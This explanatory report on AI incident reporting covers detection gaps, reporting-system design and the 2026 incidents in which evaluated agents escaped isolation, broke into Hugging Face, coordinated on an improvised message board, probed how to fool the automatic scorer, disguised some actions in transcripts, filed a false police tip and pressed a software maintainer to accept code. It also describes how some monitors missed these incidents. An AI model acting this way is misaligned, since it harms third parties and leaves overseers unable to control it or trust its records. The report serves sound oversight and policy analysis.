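Even the organisations that an agent breaks into may not notice. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity. Developers also miss incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to review.

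Someone who notices an event must then recognise that a rule covers it. The standard federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events in which a computer system or its information is the target. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST, the US standards agency, that such definitions don't fit cases where an authorised AI agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

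Companies can also exploit the definition of a reportable incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes US states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their notification rules. Companies then failed to report thefts where the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

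Many people who recognise a problem never tell the authorities. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers reported product problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency only 10%. A clinic that has a problem with a booking assistant built on Heron will probably complain to the company that sold the assistant, which might not tell Heron's developer. Companies also stay silent because they fear lawsuits.

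Incident investigations can fail because a model may respond differently the next time, even under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem. The evidence may also have disappeared. According to a TechRadar article, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of one breach after 84 days.

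Investigating incidents can lower the count of independent failures by showing that separate reports have the same cause. SC Media reports that Irregular, which runs tests for several developers, traced its customers' separate disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario.

Finally, companies and regulators may not share their findings. Published findings can be hard to compare, because one company may report a "safety anomaly" where another reports a "cyber incident", as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out.

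### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose Heron causes 1,000 harmful events in a year. People detect 40% of them, recognise half of those as reportable, and report 60% of the ones they recognise. The regulator receives 120 reports. The next year Heron causes only 700 harmful events, but better monitoring detects 80% of them. If the other rates stay the same, the regulator receives 168 reports, 40% more than the year before, even though the number of harmful events fell by 30%.

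AISI began monitoring its evaluations in real time after its agents acted against real targets. If it reports more incidents next year, that may be because it is catching more of them.

Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, a measure of how much people used the model. If people gave Heron 10 million tasks in the first year and 20 million in the second, reports fell 30%, from 12 per million tasks to 8.4. The true rate of harmful events fell 65%, from 100 per million to 35. Dividing by use gives the right direction in this example, but the reports still understate the fall because detection changed.

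An incident rate also depends on its denominator. The number of users is a poor measure of exposure when one person asks a few questions and another leaves a hundred agents running overnight. For agents, the number of tasks or hours of unsupervised work would be better. Developers have these figures, but California doesn't require incident reports to include any measure of use.

Two figures from 2026 do have denominators, but even these rates can mislead. AISI found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs come to about 2 in 100,000, nearly 4,000 times lower. The gap doesn't measure how safe the models are relative to each other. AISI's agents had internet access and fewer safeguards, so Eurasia Review warns against reading its result as a failure rate for commercial products. Anthropic's total may include many runs in which the model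 had no way to reach a real system. A fairer comparison would count only runs in which the model had an opportunity to do harm.

Even the number of incidents depends on what people count as one incident. AISI described 19 separate actions from 10 runs in one incident report, so a database could record 1, 10 or 19 incidents.

Some industries can estimate how many events they miss. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one.

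When two sources cover the same events, researchers can use the overlap to estimate the total number of incidents, as ecologists do to count animals. Suppose a regulator has 60 incidents on file, an independent database has 40, and 12 appear in both. The regulator has found 12 of the database's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all incidents, there were 60 / 0.3 = 200 in total. That assumes the two sources find incidents independently. In practice, both are likely to include spectacular incidents and miss minor ones, so the true total is probably higher than 200.

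### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems in terms of seven design choices. The table applies their scheme to California's SB 53 and to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary US programme that many regard as the best of its kind.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mostly accountability |
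| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or governments | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers, and optionally the public, to the state's disaster agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazards as well as incidents | Mostly harm events |
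| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | NASA shares safety lessons | Anonymised annual summary; possible penalties for failing to report |

In the fourth choice, "hazard" means a condition inside the system, which is narrower than its meaning in the International AI Safety Report. Heron's tendency to try any password it finds would be a hazard. It becomes a situation when a customer installs Heron on a server with a password file. If Heron tries a password from the file and the login fails, that is a near miss, but if it gets in and deletes records, that is a harm event.

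Near misses matter because the worst events are too rare to learn from one at a time. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a serious incident with much less harm, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. But a near miss is useful only if its cause could also produce serious harm. A hundred reports of Heron opening the wrong folder may reveal little about how it would behave in control of a power station. Reports of near misses should therefore explain the circumstances, including what the user asked for and what stopped the model.

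### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and found that few try to combine learning with punishment. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet about it, but a regulator that promises never to act on reports can't hold anyone responsible. Industries therefore usually set up a separate system for each purpose.

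The FAA handed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) over to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA can't use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and some of the information in them was not available from any other source.

The US rail regulator copied this model and also had NASA run its programme, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator are not enough to make companies take part. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the industry early in the design of ASRS.

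AI companies may resemble the railways more than the airlines in this respect. They compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Wei and Heim also worry that close cooperation could give AI companies too much influence over their regulators.

Mandatory reporting works better for severe harm, because it doesn't depend on goodwill. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main US database of problems with medical products. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. When companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%.

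Too many separate reporting requirements can make incident data hard to combine, though. US cybersecurity has this problem, with at least 45 federal requirements spread over 22 agencies. Pesticide incident reporting also involves many bodies, from poison control centres to the World Health Organization, but its local, state and national systems are connected and pass reports upwards.

These lessons suggest that AI needs a narrow mandatory system for serious harm and a separate, non-punitive one for near misses. This is a reasonable starting point, although Wei and Heim didn't calculate whether the benefits of incident reporting would justify its costs.

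### What each collection misses

Among the public databases, the AI Incident Database and similar projects accept submissions from anyone and check them before publication, while the OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically. These databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they miss events that nobody outside the company noticed and harms whose victims don't know that AI was involved. They probably also miss routine harms that journalists no longer find interesting, so a sudden rise in entries may reflect greater media attention. Wei and Heim add that the entries often lack the technical detail needed to explain a failure.

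Confidential mandatory reports can contain that detail because they come from the company with the logs. They leave out events below the legal threshold, which under the US state laws include most near misses, and events the developer failed to detect or decided not to classify as reportable. Outsiders can't read the reports, so they can't check whether a company with few reports has a safe model or weak monitoring.

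Companies can also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange for collective learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a government authority. An exchange could help one developer block an attack that another has already seen, before any regulator finishes investigating.

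An industry exchange can't reliably cover developers outside the group or harms that only customers have seen. Members may also withhold anything that would help a competitor or embarrass them, and Wei and Heim list antitrust law as another source of uncertainty. The public can't use a private exchange to count incidents.

Each collection could help fill the gaps in the others if someone could match entries about the same event. A regulator could match its own confidential files with the public databases and use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both had missed. The companies' exchange would be harder to include unless its members agreed to give each event a shared reference number.

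### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The practices refer to AI as "super intelligence", the government's preferred term.

According to the National Law Review, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the measures that keep them under human oversight. Because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target, an agent could cause one without breaking into any system, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident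 but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions are broader than California's because a control incident doesn't require an injury or deception. Heron's undisguised escape from its sealed network would almost certainly be a control incident, though SB 53's deception clause would not cover it. An attempt that a firewall stopped would probably be a near miss. People could still disagree about what counts as "significant".

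The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced. Suppose Heron reads a web page with hidden instructions to send a customer's files to a stranger, a trick called prompt injection. If Heron sends the files, the action counts as instructed under the practices, so it is not a control incident. The same applies if someone has secretly trained the model to misbehave in response to a particular signal.

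This exclusion makes some sense, since defending against attackers is a different job from finding out why an agent broke its limits unprompted. But according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, an expert at the identity security vendor BeyondTrust objects that investigators often don't know an agent's intention when an incident happens. At that point, they have a record of which account acted and what it did. A company that excluded suspected attacks too early could lose real control failures from its data. It would be safer to record every event first and label the cause after the investigation.

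To make such an investigation possible, the agencies recommend preserving the model's parameters, versions saved during training, the test environment and the network logs. Investigators should also have time-stamped, tamper-protected logs that let them reconstruct the agent's actions and written reasoning. The practices also cover actions that the software rejected, which are easy to overlook but especially useful for studying near misses. If Heron asked ten times to open a forbidden file and was refused each time, a log of completed actions would omit all ten attempts.

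The agencies want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. This is wise because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong or misleading. But participants in NIST's workshop warned that prompts and outputs kept as evidence may contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies say developers should notify everyone whose systems were compromised in an incident and meet their legal reporting duties. The agencies also ask developers to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and an NSA centre, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

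NIST isn't a regulator, so its role here looks a little like NASA's in aviation. But developers have less reason to trust this arrangement than pilots have to trust ASRS. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Fable in June. Six days before the practices came out, the White House's AI task force also threatened companies that failed to report.

A different objection, from a TechRadar article, is that the practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, while about half of the incidents reached outsiders who were doing neither. The agencies recommend that developers monitor the model, its software, the host machine and the network. The article points out that this list omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. The agencies also ask developers to cancel only the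 credentials they control, so victims have to find and cancel the rest themselves.

His company has a commercial interest in this subject, and the practices do partly cover victims, since developers are supposed to notify them and share timelines and transcripts. But he is right that victims need more than a notification. They also have valuable evidence. A hospital's server logs can show what Heron did there even if Heron has altered the developer's logs. If the hospital keeps its logs for three months and hears about the intrusion after four, it will already have deleted that evidence.

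MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response, and that the update may include a section on misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines.

### How wide should reporting be?

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act leaves out too much. Thresholds based on training computation are a poor measure of an agent's risk, which depends more on how independently it works, where people use it and which tools it has. A less capable model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions.

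Developers of open-weight models can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so requiring them to report incidents produces few reports. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models. They also call for common standards and for systems that make reporting cheaper.

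The usual objection to a wide definition of an incident is that serious cases get lost among minor ones. Wei and Heim warn that thresholds set too low could overwhelm the system with reports, and that ordinary product complaints could crowd out safety problems.

How serious this is depends on how many reports the agency can read. Suppose a narrow reporting duty produces 2,000 reports a year, of which 30 are serious, while a wide one produces 100,000, of which 50 are serious. An automatic filter flags 90% of the serious reports and 2% of the others for a person to read. Under the narrow duty, staff read about 66 reports and find 27 serious cases. Under the wide duty, they would have to read about 2,044 reports to find 45. If they have time for only 500, they will find about 11, fewer than under the narrow duty.

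So the reply is a good argument against sending a small office a huge volume of reports, but it doesn't justify ignoring open models and agents. In other industries, local or specialised systems handle minor cases and pass on only those with wider lessons. Companies that host open models or sell agent software could similarly collect reports from their customers and forward the serious ones and any new kinds of near miss. The government would still have to check what these companies left out, because they would have the same reasons as developers to withhold embarrassing cases.

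## What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI found that agents in their own tests had also targeted real organisations. These cases are unusually well documented because the companies published long accounts of them and let outsiders examine some of the evidence.

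### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents started getting out on 8 July through a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

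A research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous agent system had run the entire intrusion and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was behind the attack. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attacker took between 9 and 13 July.

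OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents misusing its systems. This activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face attack, but staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on a third company's platform. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

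OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began. It might have learned this much later if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, or if Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials the attacker took.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs from May onward, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the shared software server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

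On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the server failed on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator control of the server, responders took it offline and repaired it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

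OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, but the responders on 27 June had already worked out what the agents were doing. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the message board was, and better detection would not have solved that problem. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because someone would have had to explain in writing on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, or on 27 June why agents on the internet or on an improvised message board were nothing to worry about.

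### What the August investigations found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

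OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them joined the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Some coordinated the others, assigned tasks and agreed on rules for avoiding conflicts. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

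Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret codes that prove a task is complete. But they chose not to use it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

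Keeping the answers off the internet would remove the reason for the attack if the agents were trying to get the answers, but not if they were trying to fool the scorer.

Many of the agents were working on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that the model probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. In some cases the training procedure had rewarded this probing, because an agent that broke the rules got the right result.

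The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The reports may describe different records, but an investigator who works from transcripts needs to know which account is right.

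### What they left open

The outside investigation covered only a period that OpenAI chose, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or its planned repairs. The account of how training encouraged the behaviour therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

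There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data left out some of the relevant activity, and they couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their findings, but their admission shows that investigators can depend on a company's goodwill even when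 it doesn't pay them.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its most reassuring claim either. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in commercial products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym tasks. It also says an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging for customers, but OpenAI ran the experiments after it knew what to look for. The results also depend on product protections that were absent from the research setting where the breach happened.

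### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents involving six runs. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet.

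Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. The exact 95% interval is about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000, but it assumes that every run was an independent trial with the same chance of an incident, and these runs were not. All six used test environments from Irregular that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, although the instructions told the model that it had no connection. Four of the six attacked the same company, because a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website.

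The rate therefore depends on how often a run gave the model an open route and a reason to take it, and on how often the model then attacked. Only the second measures the model's propensity to attack. A rate of 4 in 100,000 could mean that 10 runs offered the opportunity and the model attacked in 60% of them, or that 6,000 did and it attacked in 0.1%. Repairing the connection would bring the rate close to zero without changing the model.

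Anthropic later tested this propensity in a simulated version of one incident. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how closely these figures match behaviour on the real internet. Even so, for anyone about to run such a test with a faulty connection, the 80% figure would be a better warning than 4 in 100,000.

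The July count was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They showed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious as these four.

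Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. This is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, but probably only because the model had no chance to attack anyone in most of the added transcripts.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI had publicly warned about its own, and involved 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike Anthropic's incidents, it involved no faulty connection.

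The pooled rate of about 8% averages over large differences between the models. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5. Scientific American reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. That leaves nine out-of-bounds runs for Mythos 5 and none for the other five models. If AISI had divided the 122 runs evenly among its seven models, Mythos 5 would have had about 17 and gone out of bounds in about half of them. All the runs came from two cyber challenges, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, so these figures are specific to those tasks.

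AISI discovered the incident when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and contained it within about an hour. The agents' attempts failed. In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI knows of no harm, but it considers this sequence the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

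Google and Meta had incidents as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions breaches at three AI companies that involved a single supplier of evaluations, and treats Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures of models. The supplier's environments explain why so many agents could reach real systems at once, so breaches at several companies are weaker evidence of a general tendency than they seem. But some models kept attacking after they had seen signs that the target was real, which the environments don't explain.

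### How long nobody knew

The longest delays came before the developer noticed an incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed the model to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It had prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

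Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the event. It notified them nine days later, on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Only a ninth of that delay came after the discovery. Anthropic would have met a reporting deadline of 15 days from discovery, which would have ended 87 days after the event. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline, which would have ended after 75 days, but notifying the police at that deadline would have been only six days sooner.

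The same calculation for the other cases, using the companies' own dates, gives similar results when detection is slow. The last two columns are hypothetical because they don't account for whether the event was legally reportable.

| Case | Event | Developer discovers it | Developer tells those affected | End of a 72-hour deadline | End of a 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, when the break-in began | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 12 | Day 24 |
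| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | April | Day 85 to 114 | Three days after discovery, if reachable | Day 88 to 117 | Day 100 to 129 |
| Philadelphia | 18 July | Day 72 | Day 81 | Day 75 | Day 87 |

Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, until August. OpenAI reported a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to Australia 84 days after it happened. The 84-day total doesn't separate detection time from reporting time, so it can't show whether a shorter reporting deadline would have helped.

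AISI, which had general network monitoring, noticed its incident within about three days. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen told Fortune (2026) he found it concerning that the tests in Anthropic's July cases seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic agrees that such monitoring would have helped and has since added more. For the people affected by an incident, real-time monitoring probably matters more than whether the reporting deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

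### Which reporting duties applied

California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That makes sense for most of the law's categories, since the breach injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe.

The deception clause is a harder case because it doesn't require an injury. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, so the exemption for tests designed to bring out deception probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. Their target was mostly the automatic grader, and it is debatable whether a grader counts as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception would also have to demonstrate a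 materially increased risk of catastrophe. A regulator could reasonably have decided either way.

The evidence on deception also came out late. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, they would have ended on 4 August, but the reports with the details did not appear until 26 August. A company can honestly conclude in the first two weeks that a clause does not apply and learn later that it might.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that the governor vetoed, thinks the governor was wrong to prefer the narrower law. New York's Act was not yet in force in July. Even if it had been, its shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the Act copies California's definition.

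The European Commission learned of the breach before the public did. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach calls for a first report within five days, which would have been 25 July. But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that led the attack. The counterargument is that Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use.

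GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the first argument because it was a commercial product that also took part in the attack. If the Act covered Sol's share of the attack but not the research model's, a developer would have to report only the smaller part of the incident. This would be strange for a law concerned with the most capable models, which developers often use in-house first.

The smaller cases fall further outside these laws. The false tip injured nobody, and neither did AISI's runs, as far as AISI knows. AISI would not have had to report its runs anyway, because the duties fall on developers, not testers. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic still notified the government agencies its models had affected and briefed the White House, including about a second government website where a model had submitted forms it should have left unsent. Much of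 the public record therefore exists because companies chose to disclose. They also had a reason to be careful about how much they said, since an AI safety non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### What tests had missed

Pre-release tests had given some warning of these tendencies. Anthropic's system cards had described a model that rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business and another that searched for users' credentials without permission. But Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

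ExploitGym scores one agent on one task, so its results could not show what 1,200 agents would do once they could talk to each other. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, so a developer could have underestimated the group even with perfect measurements of each agent's skill.

The incidents also showed that developers' first explanations can be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to faulty test environments, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the setting was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that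 let it continue, and regrets basing such strong claims on the model's own statements.

Restarting the runs also weakened the most hopeful finding in the July report. One research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic took as a possible sign that newer models behave better. In most of the restarted runs, however, the model continued the attack. An incident report would have accurately recorded that the model stopped, but readers could easily have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

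The same research showed that one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, at least in cases the company already knows about.

Causes in training are harder to establish. OpenAI found examples of training that had rewarded rule-breaking, while Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions, including whether a developer's planned repairs would address the cause. It also wants them to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company.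 METR's agreement with Anthropic gives investigators eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information with them.

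## Turning evidence into enforceable duties

A regulator often has to act on whatever evidence exists that week, for example by allowing or stopping a release, whereas an investigator who can't establish why a model attacked someone can leave the question open. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the regulator wants to do with it.

### Five uses for one test result

Heron's developer counted 31 break-ins in 50 programs. A government could use that result to decide whether a law covers Heron, to permit or stop its release, to inform the public, to prove that the developer broke the law, or to write better rules.

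Test results are least useful for deciding which models a law should cover, because the law has to say who must run tests before anyone has run them. Legislators therefore use computation as a proxy for risk. If the duties are light, it is better to cover too many models than too few, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some paperwork, whereas missing a dangerous model leaves its developer with no duties under the law. The Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, however, criticises the broad definition in a vetoed Californian bill and warns that rules written for chatbots could also hold back world models, which might make self-driving cars safer.

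A regulator that decides on releases can err by delaying a harmless model or allowing a dangerous one. It can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A plausible sign of danger can therefore be enough to justify delaying a release.

Developers can give the public quite uncertain evidence, provided they publish the uncertainty with it. "31 of 50, so probably between 47% and 75%" is more informative than "strong performance on cyber tasks", which could mean almost anything.

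A court should be much surer before it punishes a company, but it usually has to establish what the company did, which is easier to prove than what a model might do. If Heron's developer promised extra safeguards above 25 break-ins, and released Heron without them after it exceeded that number, the test log and the release date prove the breach without any need to show that Heron would have harmed a hospital.

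Legislators can tolerate many individual mistakes in developers' reports, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancel out over hundreds of reports. A mistake that every developer makes is a much bigger problem. If all developers test with poor tools, legislators will think the whole industry's models are less capable than they are.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for release, and 100 of them have a dangerous capability. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The second column of figures shows what happens if weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%.

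| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 47% | 31% |

Even with the better test, a flagged model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous. A flag alone would therefore fall just short of the usual standard of proof in American civil cases, which is that a claim is more likely true than not. It would still be a good reason to hold a model back, unless an unnecessary delay does more harm than releasing a dangerous model.

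Even a pass may not justify release. With the better test, 810 harmless models pass for every 20 dangerous ones, or about 40 to 1. If releasing a dangerous model does more than 40 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one, the regulator should hold back even the models that pass until it has better evidence. With weak elicitation, the threshold falls to 13.5 times.

Weak elicitation triples the number of dangerous models that go unflagged. The regulator could easily mistake its effect for an improvement in the industry's safety, because the total number of flagged models falls from 170 to 130.

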